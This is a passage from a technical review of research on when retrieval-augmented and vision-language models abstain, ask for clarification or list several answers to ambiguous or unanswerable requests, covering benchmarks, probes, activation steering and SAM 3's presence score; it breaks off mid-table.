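Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They chose answerable and unanswerable questions that were similar in subject and length, so that models could not use either to tell them apart. Each model answered with and without a search tool, which allowed up to ten searches of a 2025 copy of Wikipedia.

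Searching raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the published average abstention rate fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, although the nine models' individual scores without search average 53.6%. Much of the fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average, though one of them, Kimi-K2, rose by half a point.

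| Why the question has no single answer | Example | Abstained without search | Abstained with search | Change in points without Hermes3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" | 65.0% | 60.4% | +0.4 |
| False premise | "How many eggs do tigers lay?" | 69.6% | 60.7% | −3.8 |
| Missing detail | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | 27.7% | 22.0% | −4.0 |

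"Who played Annie?" belongs in the last row, where the low abstention rate without search matters more than the drop with it. Even without searching, the models answered nearly three quarters of these questions as if the meaning were clear. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Xie and colleagues count caveats and clarifications as abstention but don't say how they would score a reply that names both Atlanta and Tbilisi.

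When the researchers raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from zero to 19, its abstention rate fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, while its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven. They call searching that brings no benefit *over-searching*. On questions that six of the models handled correctly, the models searched 0.62 times on average, when 0.36 would have been enough. Since the average is below one, they often didn't search at all, which may help explain why having the tool changed so little.

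Over-searching also costs money. Xie and colleagues added up the tokens each model wrote, a quarter of the tokens it read and 500 for every search, then divided the total by the number of correct responses. On average, the result doubled from 382 to 765 when the models could search. For most models, answering an unanswerable question was the most expensive outcome, because they kept searching for an answer that didn't exist.

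### When the passages fall short

A comparison with and without search mixes good passages with bad ones. To separate them, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in them. That answer doesn't have to be true, so a system can apply the definition without knowing the right answer.

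The researchers labelled 115 question-passage pairs by hand and judged the passage insufficient in 52. They then tested five models from 2024.

| Model | Wrong answers, sufficient passages | Wrong answers, insufficient passages | Abstained, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |
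| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |

All five abstained at least half the time, far more often than most models do when asked to locate something absent from a picture. But there were only 52 questions, so one answer changes a percentage by about two points.

Joren and colleagues also report that retrieval makes models abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. These figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts. The retrieved pages were sufficient for 77.4% of those questions, so a model that abstained only when they were insufficient would abstain on 22.6%, close to Gemini's rate. Most of the drop was therefore appropriate. The harm comes from questions that a model answered when it should have abstained, which can't be identified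 from the overall rate.

In *Knowing When You Don't Know*, Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023) built a larger test, NoMIRACL, from questions that native speakers wrote in 18 languages. A search returned up to ten Wikipedia passages for each question, and annotators checked each passage for relevance. For some questions, none was relevant. For example, the search for "What does the AC button on a calculator stand for?" returned the article on calculators, which didn't explain the button.

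NoMIRACL required models from 2023 and 2024 to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". When no passage was relevant, GPT-4 wrongly answered yes 35.5% of the time, and Llama 2 and Orca-2 did so more than 80% of the time. Mixtral had the lowest rate, 17.4%, but it also missed the answer in more than 40% of cases where a relevant passage was present. Because the models never had to write an answer, NoMIRACL measures only whether they recognise that the passages are irrelevant. A model could pass this test and still guess when asked the question directly.

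### Does telling the model to abstain help?

Newer studies give mixed results on whether an instruction is enough to prevent forced answers. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked three-part questions and supplied material that often covered only one or two parts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, filled 71% of the gaps with unsupported claims, and the older Llama 3.1 8B filled 90%. These rates fell to 0% and 6% when an added sentence told the models to use only the material and to say when it didn't cover something.

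In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) gave a similar instruction to 12 open models, with much worse results. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 questions whose passages were insufficient. Phi-4 had the lowest rate and the tiny SmolLM2-135M had the highest, but size didn't reliably predict the rate. Qwen3-32B answered 48.7% of these questions and Qwen3-14B answered 40.7%, though the smaller model also refused more questions it could have answered.

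The passages probably explain much of this difference. Mohammadi left out a whole subject, such as living costs, so the gap was fairly easy to see. Many of Chen and colleagues' passages concerned the right people and events but lacked one necessary fact. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compares both situations using the same questions. Three small models abstained reliably when the evidence was missing. When Setiawan edited a passage to support a wrong answer, the models answered 41.6% of the questions despite being explicitly told to abstain when unsure, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Similarly, in grounding, models reject a description from another photograph more readily than one with a single wrong detail.

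A subtler forced choice can remain even with an instruction. In Mohammadi's test, a model changed "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" in the material to "you need explicit consent" in its answer. It kept to the subject but reduced two possibilities to one. The study is small, with 30 cases by one author, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the default judge. A stronger judge found such exaggerations or other added claims in 17% to 19% of the parts the material covered.

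### Do varied passages reveal several readings?

A model might notice that a question has no single answer if the retrieved passages disagree. To investigate this, Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions. *Positive* passages seemed to support an answer, while *negative* ones indicated that there wasn't one, for example by stating that something is unknown. The table gives the range across six models.

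| Passages retrieved | Abstained |
|---|---|
| Only positive | 16–20% |
| At least as many positive as negative | 36–57% |
| More negative than positive | 72–84% |
| Only negative | 89–99% |

The differences are large, but the passages may not have caused them. A question that brings up only negative passages may be obviously unanswerable, such as one about a famous unsolved problem. When the researchers added ten artificial negative documents per question to the collection, average abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suggest the search ranked many of these documents too low for the models to see them.

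Abstention stayed at about 50% when a noisy web collection replaced Wikipedia, but fell to 46.5% with a live web search. Models seem more likely to guess when given a plausible passage than a useless one. Negative passages are also scarce, since people mostly write about what they know. They made up 13% to 22% of what the search returned for unanswerable questions.

Passages about three *Annie* films vary in a different way. Each supports a different answer, but the answers don't conflict, because all three actresses did play the part. They would probably all count as positive under this sorting. None of these experiments varied how many readings of the question the passages covered, so they don't show whether such a mix would lead a model to list all three actresses.

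Genuine conflict between retrieved documents doesn't reliably prevent forced answers either. According to Mohammadi, Zhang and Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (2026) found that models answer too readily when the evidence conflicts. In Setiawan's experiment, models often repeated the misleading passage even though it appeared among other retrieved passages.

Comparing readings explicitly may work better than relying on the model to detect them. In *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?", which GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answered with "Quasimodo". Their method uses no search. It prompts the model to answer the question from several angles, such as history and fiction, then turns each answer into an embedding and measures how far, on average, the embeddings point away from their weighted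 centre. If they diverge too much, the system abstains and explains the conflict.

The weight given to each possible answer affects whether a system treats a question as ambiguous. Suppose three answers about Annie, each from a different film, have embeddings at right angles to one another. With equal weights, their average angle from the centre is about 55 degrees. If the most famous film gets 90% of the weight and the others get 5% each, the weighted average falls to about 13 degrees, and the system may well return that film's actress as if the question were clear. The same could happen with retrieved passages if a system weighted each film by the number of passages that mention it.

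### Checking the passages before answering

The simplest check, abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient, would discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient passages, sometimes from memory and sometimes by a lucky guess on a yes-or-no question. They therefore combined an automatic judgment of sufficiency with the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right, and had the system abstain when the combined score was too low. Among the questions the system answered, accuracy was 2–10% higher than when it used the model's estimate alone. The sufficiency judgment did not improve accuracy for Gemma on one difficult dataset.

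Chen and colleagues' check, RINSE, runs before the language model writes anything. It adds up three scores:

- how well the passages cover each piece of the question;
- whether any passage contains text that a question-answering model prefers to "no answer";
- whether a small language model's internal state, after reading the passages together, resembles its state for sufficient evidence.

Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, RINSE scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. GPT-6 Luna, a model from 2026, reached 78.4% when asked directly. The comparison puts GPT-6 Luna at a slight disadvantage because its answers were limited to yes or no, which produced many ties, each counted as half.

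Placing RINSE in front of the 12 open models reduced the average share of insufficient cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, and the share of sufficient cases they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%. It stopped about 20% of the unwarranted answers and 9% of the legitimate ones. This is better than blocking questions at random, but the models still answered about half of the insufficient cases.

Prompting gave a better trade-off between abstention and accuracy in Xie and colleagues' tests. Across six models with search, showing examples of good abstention raised the average abstention rate from 50.2% to 63.4% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.6%. The same models abstained about 52% of the time on average without search or the examples, so adding the examples more than reversed the drop in abstention that came with search. However, the two studies used different models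 and questions, and most of Chen and colleagues' passages were meant to contain almost enough information to answer the question.

A separate check for conflict can catch misleading passages. Setiawan's version cut the answer rate on misleading questions from 41.6% to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. A second method, which checked whether the passages supported the answer, recovered those answers but failed when the model's memory and the misleading passage contained the same mistake. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) scores sufficiency, reliability and conflict separately so that it can respond differently to each problem. It searches again if another search has at least a 10% estimated chance of making the evidence sufficient. Otherwise, it can stop and abstain.

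Most of these checks would probably let "Who played Annie?" through. Five passages about the 2014 film contain a plausible answer, so they count as sufficient. Passages about all three films may count as sufficient too. For the question "What sport does Mia play?", Joren and colleagues count one passage about a Mia who plays basketball and another about a Mia who plays volleyball as sufficient, because together they can answer the question whichever Mia the user means. That is a good reason to give both answers, but a system that takes "sufficient" to mean it can give just one will still have to guess.

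A more suitable check would take an answer from each passage separately and compare the answers. If they name three actresses from three films, the system should list all three or ask which film the user means. If all five passages are about the same film, the answers would match, and the system would need a second search to find other versions.

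## Do models notice the ambiguity they ignore?

A robot that hands over one of three red mugs may have missed the other two, in which case it needs better perception. If it detected all three and picked one anyway, it only needs to respond differently.

GPT-4o's written reasoning on *RACQUET* often mentioned several candidates that its answers left out, which suggests that models sometimes notice the alternatives. Most answers come without such reasoning, so researchers also ask a model directly whether a request is ambiguous, replace a request for a box with a yes-or-no question, or examine the numbers the model computes internally. Each method finds some information that the ordinary answers don't show, but often less than the headline figures suggest.

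### Asking whether a question is ambiguous

Su and Cardie took their 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that Min and colleagues built in 2020 from real search questions. For each ambiguous question, AmbigQA includes one rewrite per plausible reading, so "Who played Annie?" would become one question per film. Of the 1,000 questions, 575 are ambiguous, with about 4.3 rewrites each, and the other 425 are clear.

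Each model answered the questions and, in a separate test, labelled them "ambiguous" or "unambiguous". Without supporting passages, eight of the ten models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. When answering, none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models detect the ambiguity but don't indicate it in their answers.

However, a model that labelled every question ambiguous would get all the ambiguous ones right. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging a model's accuracy on ambiguous questions with its accuracy on clear ones. Tossing a coin, or always giving the same label, scores 50%. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from Su and Cardie's published rates for questions without passages.

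| Model | Ambiguous questions labelled ambiguous | Clear questions labelled ambiguous | Balanced accuracy | Asked for clarification (ambiguous / clear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 62.2% | 2.3% / 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 61.9% | 0.3% / 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 59.2% | 0.5% / 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 54.6% | 0.5% / 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 53.6% | 4.9% / 5.4% |
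| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 50.8% | 1.9% / 2.8% |

The other four models fall within the same range. GPT-4o correctly labelled the largest number of ambiguous questions, but it also called most of the clear ones ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B did barely better than chance. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification on every question it would have labelled ambiguous, it would have done so for about 654 of every 1,000 questions, and about 220 of those requests would have been unnecessary.

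The rewrites are a useful further check because they keep the topic but remove the ambiguity. GPT-4o still called 65% of them ambiguous, and GPT-4.1 called 52% ambiguous.

Some of these false alarms may come from the prompt, which defined an ambiguous question very broadly, as any that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", and asked the model to list the possible interpretations. AmbigQA's annotators may also have missed some readings that the models found. Both problems would make the models look worse at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones than they are.

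A model that correctly labels a question as ambiguous may not have found the right ambiguity. Su and Cardie used GPT-5 to sort the models' explanations by type and compared them with human ones. The models' explanations too often cited a name shared by several people or things, as in "Who is Ben Stone?" They too rarely cited missing scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

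When the models were given supporting passages, their labelling improved but they asked for clarification even less. Balanced accuracy rose for nine of the ten models, from an average of 56% to 60%. Much of the change in labels was a general shift towards "unambiguous". GPT-4o, for example, labelled more of the clear questions correctly (64% instead of 38%) but fewer of the ambiguous ones (62% instead of 80%). Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, without checking whether the passages support several.

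Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most clarifying questions. Without passages, it asked them slightly more often when a question was clear than when it was ambiguous, so they don't show that it noticed the ambiguity. With passages, it asked for clarification on 2.4% of the ambiguous questions and 0.5% of the clear ones. That is more selective, but it amounts to only about 16 questions.

These models can therefore tell ambiguous questions from clear ones slightly better than chance, and they hardly use that ability when they answer. It seems too strong to say they "know" a question is ambiguous. All the models in the main test date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at telling the two apart.

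### Asking yes or no instead of asking for a box

Changing the question has a much larger effect when the described thing is not in the picture. Ma and colleagues asked models to say yes or no to whether it was there. For descriptions that Li and colleagues had edited to include a wrong detail, the models correctly answered "no" 87% to 91% of the time. When asked for a box around the described thing, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected at most 30.5% of the edited descriptions.

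That comparison combines two studies that used different prompts. Ma and colleagues' own test on RefCOCOg is better controlled, but its absent-referent requests, which make up 30% of the test, are swapped descriptions and are easier. Qwen2.5-VL-7B drew a box for each request, and the researchers tried several rules for deciding whether to return it. A response is scored as correct if it returns the right box when the referent is present or abstains when the referent is absent.

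| Rule for abstaining | Requests handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Never abstain | 60.6% |
| Abstain if the model's reply contains no box | 66% |
| Abstain if the model answers "no" to the yes-or-no question | 84.1% |
| Abstain if its probability of "yes" is below a tuned cut-off | 87.7% |
| Abstain if a trained verifier gives a low score | 88.8% |

When asked for a box, the model declined only 17% of the swapped descriptions, but its yes-or-no answers must have rejected at least 78% of them. Abstaining can't improve the score on requests whose referent is present, so all of the 23.5-percentage-point gain had to come from the 30% whose referent was absent. By the same arithmetic, the yes-or-no answers discarded at most about 9 correct boxes for every 100 requests with a referent, so the model wasn't saying "no" to everything.

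When asked for a box, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B declined 66% of the swapped descriptions, so its ordinary behaviour was closer to its yes-or-no answers. Those answers still gave a better overall score.

The yes-or-no question works less well on RefBench-PRO, where it led to the right outcome for 52% of requests. The target is present in five sixths of the benchmark's requests, and Qwen2.5-VL correctly locates 66% of those targets. If it never abstained, it would therefore score roughly 55% overall, so the yes-or-no check apparently rejected too many targets that were present.

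A correct "no" doesn't prove that the model had noticed the described object was missing when it drew a box. The yes-or-no question may prompt it to compare the description with the picture in a way it otherwise wouldn't. The question also makes either answer equally acceptable, while a request for a box presupposes that there is something to find.

The last row of the table shows a trained *verifier*, which estimates whether the referent is in the picture. It did best on swapped descriptions, the kind it was trained on, but rejected only 33% to 38% of the edited ones. It seems to have learned whether a description broadly fits a picture, which helps little when one detail is wrong. The model's own yes-or-no answer is much better at catching wrong details.

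### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes a request, each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict something from these activations, such as whether the thing the request refers to is absent. Probes are usually linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results.

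A model's activations can reveal information it computed without being asked. Ma and colleagues found that a simple probe on Qwen2.5-VL's activations did as well as their verifier, even though they gave the model only the photograph and the description and didn't ask whether the object was there. The activations therefore contained some information about the object's absence, though the verifier's results on edited descriptions suggest that this information was coarse.

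In *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) compared such a signal with the model's answers. They asked questions such as "What color is the dog?" about both an original picture and a copy with one object edited out. One of their models was Qwen3-VL-30B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them to process each token.

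Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the router's probabilities at the word in the question that named the object, before the model wrote anything. On held-out pictures, the probe detected whether the object was present with 98.5% accuracy. In a smaller set that a researcher had checked by hand, the model's ordinary answers were right for only 37.2% of the pictures without the object. For the rest, it answered as if the object were there, for example by giving the colour of a dog that wasn't in the picture.

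A probe on the object's name alone did no better than chance, so the wording of the question didn't reveal whether the object was in the picture. But every picture without the object had been edited, so the routing probe may partly have detected traces of the editing. Asking about another object that is still in the edited picture would be a good test of this. On pictures from a different dataset, the probability that the routing probe scored a random picture without the object above a random one with it fell from 0.999 to 0.81, which is still well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

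The model could also report that the object was missing when the prompt raised that possibility. Guo and colleagues added an instruction to check whether the object was in the picture and to say so if it wasn't. With this instruction, the model answered correctly for 83% of the pictures without the object, up from 37%. Its accuracy on pictures with the object fell from 96% to 89%.

Riedler and colleagues studied a problem closer to that of the three mugs. They trained linear classifiers on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether a question could refer to several things in the picture. The questions came from two existing datasets, ClearVQA and AQuA. Half the questions in the test sets were ambiguous, so chance is 50%.

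| What the classifier could use | ClearVQA | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the question | 59.2% | 83.7% |
| Features from other image-and-text models | 59.7–66.3% | 88.5–91.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B's activations | 77.2% | 93.8% |

The 77.2% on ClearVQA is better evidence than the 93.8% on AQuA that the model had related the question to the picture. A classifier that never saw the pictures reached 83.7% on AQuA, so the ambiguous and clear questions there evidently differ in wording, and much of the model's score could come from that. Wording was much less help on ClearVQA.

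The ClearVQA labels are also somewhat uncertain. One annotator relabelled the 1,928 questions, all intended to be ambiguous, and found that only 995 clearly were. Riedler and colleagues kept those and the 633 labelled clearly unambiguous. Errors in these labels would limit any classifier's accuracy.

### Changing the activations to test their effect

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may never combine the activations the way the probe does. A stronger test, called *activation steering*, is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues did with their gender directions.

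Riedler and colleagues began with two responses to each ambiguous question, one that asks for clarification or lists the candidates and one that commits to a single candidate. They offered both responses as options in a multiple-choice prompt and recorded the activations when the chosen letter stood for each. The *steering vector* for a layer is the average difference:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the layer's activations for the response that addresses the ambiguity, and h⁻ is its activations for the response that commits. While the model writes an answer to a new question, the software replaces the activations h with

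h′ = h + αv

A positive α is meant to encourage clarification or enumeration, and a negative α to discourage it. Riedler and colleagues applied this to five neighbouring layers, where the vectors distinguished the two kinds of response with at least 99% accuracy.

Although ambiguity could be read from these directions almost perfectly, adding them had little effect on its own: all three models asked for clarification on less than 20% of ClearVQA's ambiguous questions. Qwen3-VL asked 3% of the time with steering alone, 44% with only an instruction to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, and 92% with both.

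Combining the instruction with steering also made the models too cautious with clear questions. Across both datasets, they asked for clarification or listed candidates on 86.4% of the ambiguous questions and 66.3% of the clear ones. AmbiSteer reduces this problem by using the classifier to choose the sign of α, so that it encourages these responses only when the classifier predicts ambiguity. The rates fell to 73.6% for ambiguous questions and 17.0% for clear ones, and the share of questions handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0%.

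The 59.0% average was for the instruction with constant steering, not an unmodified model. The instruction alone averaged 61.6%, so AmbiSteer beat ordinary prompting by about 15 percentage points. Testing a version where the classifier only decides whether to include the instruction would show how much of that advantage requires steering.

The classifier always used Qwen3-VL's activations, even when it was steering InternVL3.5 or Molmo2, so this result doesn't show that all three models had detected the ambiguity. However, classifiers trained on InternVL3.5's and Molmo2's own activations were about as accurate.

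Improving the classifier would help mainly on ClearVQA, where most errors followed a wrong prediction. On AQuA, most errors occurred even though the prediction was right. Some answers also listed several candidates but contained factual errors. A human rater who checked each model's answers to 50 ambiguous AQuA questions found 9 to 16 such answers per model.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested steering on text questions. They paired ambiguous questions with nearly identical clear ones, such as "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" and the same question about "the 2006 film". They averaged the difference in activations over 64 such pairs to get a direction for ambiguity, which they scaled to unit length at each layer. They also found directions for questions about invented things and for harmful requests.

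Adding the ambiguity direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more often on ambiguous questions, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect. In one example, the model first answered 1940 to the question "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?" With the direction added, it noted in its reasoning that several bills could be meant and asked the user to specify one.

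Itai and colleagues interpret this as a change in how the model recognised its uncertainty. But adding the direction also made the model abstain more on clear questions. The direction may make the model more cautious in general, leading it to look for reasons to abstain whether or not a question is ambiguous. The subtraction result is more informative because it suggests that something along this direction contributed to the abstentions the model already made.

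The ambiguous and clear questions also didn't separate noticeably in the middle layers, where steering worked, though the pairs for invented things and harmful requests did. A linear classifier might still tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, because the measure of separation depends on how much the activations vary in all directions. Itai and colleagues cite Zhuoxuan Zhang and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a very small number of neurons strongly signaled ambiguity, and that changing them shifted a model from answering to asking.

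These experiments show that changing activations can make models ask more questions, but not that a model has a finished judgment about ambiguity that it withholds. To test that, researchers would need to change only the signal for ambiguity and check whether the model asks more about ambiguous questions but no more about clear ones.

### Hidden objects and misleading views

In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used computer-generated rooms to study questions that can't be answered because the view is poor, as in the dark kitchen. They placed one object in front of another to hide part or nearly all of it, then asked models about the hidden object's visibility, position, depth or size. When less than 5% of the object was visible, the visibility question could still be answered, but the correct response to the others was "Cannot determine", which was one of the options.

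| Model | Correct when the view was sufficient | Abstained when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% |

None of the eight models tested exceeded 52% on both measures. GPT-4o abstained correctly most often, but it had the lowest accuracy when the view was sufficient, so it may simply have been more cautious.

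The models did well on the questions about visibility, which suggests they could detect that an object was hidden. But they abstained only slightly more often as less of it was visible. Prompting GPT-5-mini to consider visibility first raised its correct abstentions from 8.4% to 30.4%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%. A model that can report that an object is hidden evidently can't always tell which questions it can no longer answer.

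Zhang and colleagues also moved the camera close to one of two similar objects, so that the smaller one could look larger or two identical ones could look different. GPT-5.4 judged size by this misleading appearance 61.1% of the time and abstained 16.7%. When asked which of five views would best settle the question, it chose the right one 70.9% of the time. It could often identify a better view when asked, but it rarely treated the first view as inadequate.

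A model may also fail to compute the information that would reveal an ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations to predict which object looked larger and which really was larger. The probe for apparent size worked well, but the probe for real size did little better than chance. A different kind of probe might find more, but these results suggest that the model computed only the apparent size, so there was no conflict between the two sizes for it to ignore.

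## Can a score tell a model to return nothing, or several things?

A model can use candidates' scores to decide when to return nothing or several things, but one number isn't enough for both decisions. Every candidate should score low if the described thing is absent, and several should score high if the request is ambiguous. Many systems reduce these scores to a single confidence value, which loses this distinction.

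### Low scores everywhere, or several high ones

Suppose the robot scores each of three objects on the counter separately, from 0 to 1, for how well it fits "the red mug". The table shows invented scores for the four photographs. The "best share" is the highest score divided by the sum of all three. Like a softmax probability, it measures how high the top candidate scores relative to the others.

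| Counter | Scores | Best score | Best share | Sensible reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One red mug | 0.95, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.95 | 93% | Hand it over |
| Three red mugs | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 | 0.95 | 34% | Ask, or point out all three |
| No red mug | 0.05, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.05 | 38% | "There is none" |
| Too dark to tell | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.50 | 37% | "I cannot tell" |

A robot that abstains when the best share is low will abstain on the last three counters, but the share alone doesn't determine which of the three replies it should give. If it uses the best score instead, it can detect the empty counter, but it will treat three red mugs like one and fetch whichever scores 0.95. It needs both the best score and the number of other candidates that score close to it.

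Real scores are rarely this clear-cut. For example, an orange mug can score higher than a red one in shadow. Much of the research therefore tries to make low scores more reliable, often by making separate estimates of whether the object is present and where it is.

### SAM 3's presence token

SAM 3, Meta's model for outlining everything that fits a short phrase, makes this separate estimate with a *presence token*. Carion and colleagues added it because context from the whole picture helps with recognising a thing, whereas locating it depends on a small area, so a slot that has to do both may do each less well.

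The model first combines the encoded photograph with the encoded phrase. It then runs 200 slots for possible objects alongside the presence token. The token produces one probability for the whole picture, which is the chance that the phrase fits anything in it. Each slot estimates whether its own object fits, on the assumption that something does. The final score is the product:

P(object fits) = P(object fits, given that something does) × P(something does)

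Suppose the counter holds an orange mug but no red one. The orange mug might get an object score of 0.90, since it would be the best match if there had to be one. If the presence score is 0.10, the final score is 0.09, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so SAM 3 returns nothing. If the counter holds three red mugs, the presence score might be 0.95 and the object scores 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85. The final scores are then about 0.86, 0.84 and 0.81, so SAM 3 returns all three mugs.

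The presence score is trained on every phrase, while the object scores are trained only on phrases that match something in the picture. Most detectors of this design train every slot to output "no" when the phrase matches nothing in the picture. Carion and colleagues left the slots out of those examples, which raised the overall score from 52.2 to 54.0.

That overall score is the product of two others. One measures how well the model judges whether the phrase fits anything, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The other measures how well it finds and outlines the objects when there are any. Adding the presence token improved the first score and slightly worsened the second.

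| Version | Judging presence | Finding the objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the presence token | 0.77 | 65.4 | 50.7 |
| With the presence token | 0.82 | 63.4 | 52.2 |

The choice of training phrases seems to matter more than the token. In a separate experiment with a lighter model, Carion and colleagues varied the number of phrases per image that named something absent but had led an earlier SAM 3 to outline something anyway. Increasing that number from 0 to 30 raised the presence measure from 0.44 to 0.68 and barely changed how well the model found objects.

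Carion and colleagues also replaced the token's score with the output of a separate language model that they had trained to check annotations. This raised the presence measure from 0.82 to 0.86 and the overall score from 54.0 to 61.2. People score 0.94 on presence, so the token's estimate could be improved.

Returning every match handles the three mugs, but a phrase can also have several meanings. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a computer accessory, and annotators may disagree about what counts as a "large circular shape". If half the training examples follow one reading and half the other, the model does best in training by giving each reading about 50%, and the user gets conflicting outlines that sometimes overlap. To address this, Carion and colleagues trained two versions of the final scoring step. Each example updates only the version that did better on it, so the two specialise in different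 readings. A classifier then picks one. This reduced overlapping outlines by 15%, but the choice is still forced, because the user isn't told about the second reading.

### When the presence score blocks a correct match

SAM 3 multiplies each object's score by the presence score, so the final score can't be higher than the presence score. If the presence score is 0.4, even an object score of 0.99 gives a final score of 0.396, and the model returns nothing.

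Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, found that this happens often with some phrases. They ran SAM 3 on pictures that all contained what the phrase described. For names of ordinary things, it typically returned at least one object in 99% of pictures. That fell to 91% for "shadow", "mirror" and similar phrases, and to 2% for "salient object" and "camouflaged object".

They then set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else. On a standard set of images of camouflaged animals, the overlap between SAM 3's output and the correct region rose from 0.010 to 0.469. SAM 3 also outputs a map of which pixels fit the phrase, and this map had an overlap of 0.473 before the presence score was applied. The model had therefore found a good part of the animals, but the presence score was keeping them out of the output.

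Different wordings for the same thing can have the same effect.

| Phrase | Pictures in which SAM 3 returned something | Overlap of the pixel map |
|---|---|---|
| "glass" | 93% | 0.878 |
| "see-through object" | 1% | 0.840 |
| The animal's name | 67% | 0.797 |
| "camouflaged animal" | 6% | 0.767 |

SAM 3 accepted the plain noun more often than the descriptive phrase in all 18 pairs that Wu and colleagues scored. A robot using such a model might fetch "the glass" but report that there is no "see-through cup", even though the model's pixel map marks the same object for both.

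Every picture in these tests contained the thing described, so the tests can't show whether the pixel map reliably indicates if an object is present. For the same reason, setting the presence score to 1 was bound to look helpful, even though it prevents the model from returning nothing. A map that marked the main object in each picture, whatever the phrase, would also do fairly well on "salient object". Asking for a mirror in pictures that contain glass but no mirror would better test whether the map depends on the phrase.

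SAM 3 also makes the opposite mistake. *CAFE*, a study that Wu and colleagues cite, edited pictures so the prompt no longer applied and found that SAM 3 often outlined an object anyway. Changing the cut-off would reduce one mistake but increase the other.

Wu and colleagues' own system, UNVEIL, keeps a presence score but trains it on pictures that the team had verified did not contain the thing described. It also keeps this training from changing the maps, and it uses a different cut-off for each phrase. Separate cut-offs suit a fixed list of phrases such as "shadow" and "mirror", but a robot that takes requests in any wording has no examples for setting a cut-off for each request. If the presence score is low but the map is strong, the robot could still try another wording, or show the person the object and ask whether they mean that.

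### Evidence for and against each patch

*PROVE* (Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether the referent is absent without using a separate presence score. The system divides a picture into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and takes each patch's features from an unmodified CLIP model. A small trained network then scores the evidence that each patch belongs to the referent (e⁺) and, separately, the evidence that it doesn't (e⁻).

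The system adds 1 to each, giving α = 1 + e⁺ and β = 1 + e⁻. These are the parameters of a *Beta distribution*, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion, which here is how much of the patch the referent covers. Two quantities follow:

estimated coverage = α / (α + β)

vacuity = 2 / (α + β)

*Vacuity* measures the lack of evidence. It is 1 when there is none and falls as evidence of either kind builds up.

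| Patch | Evidence for | Evidence against | Estimated coverage | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
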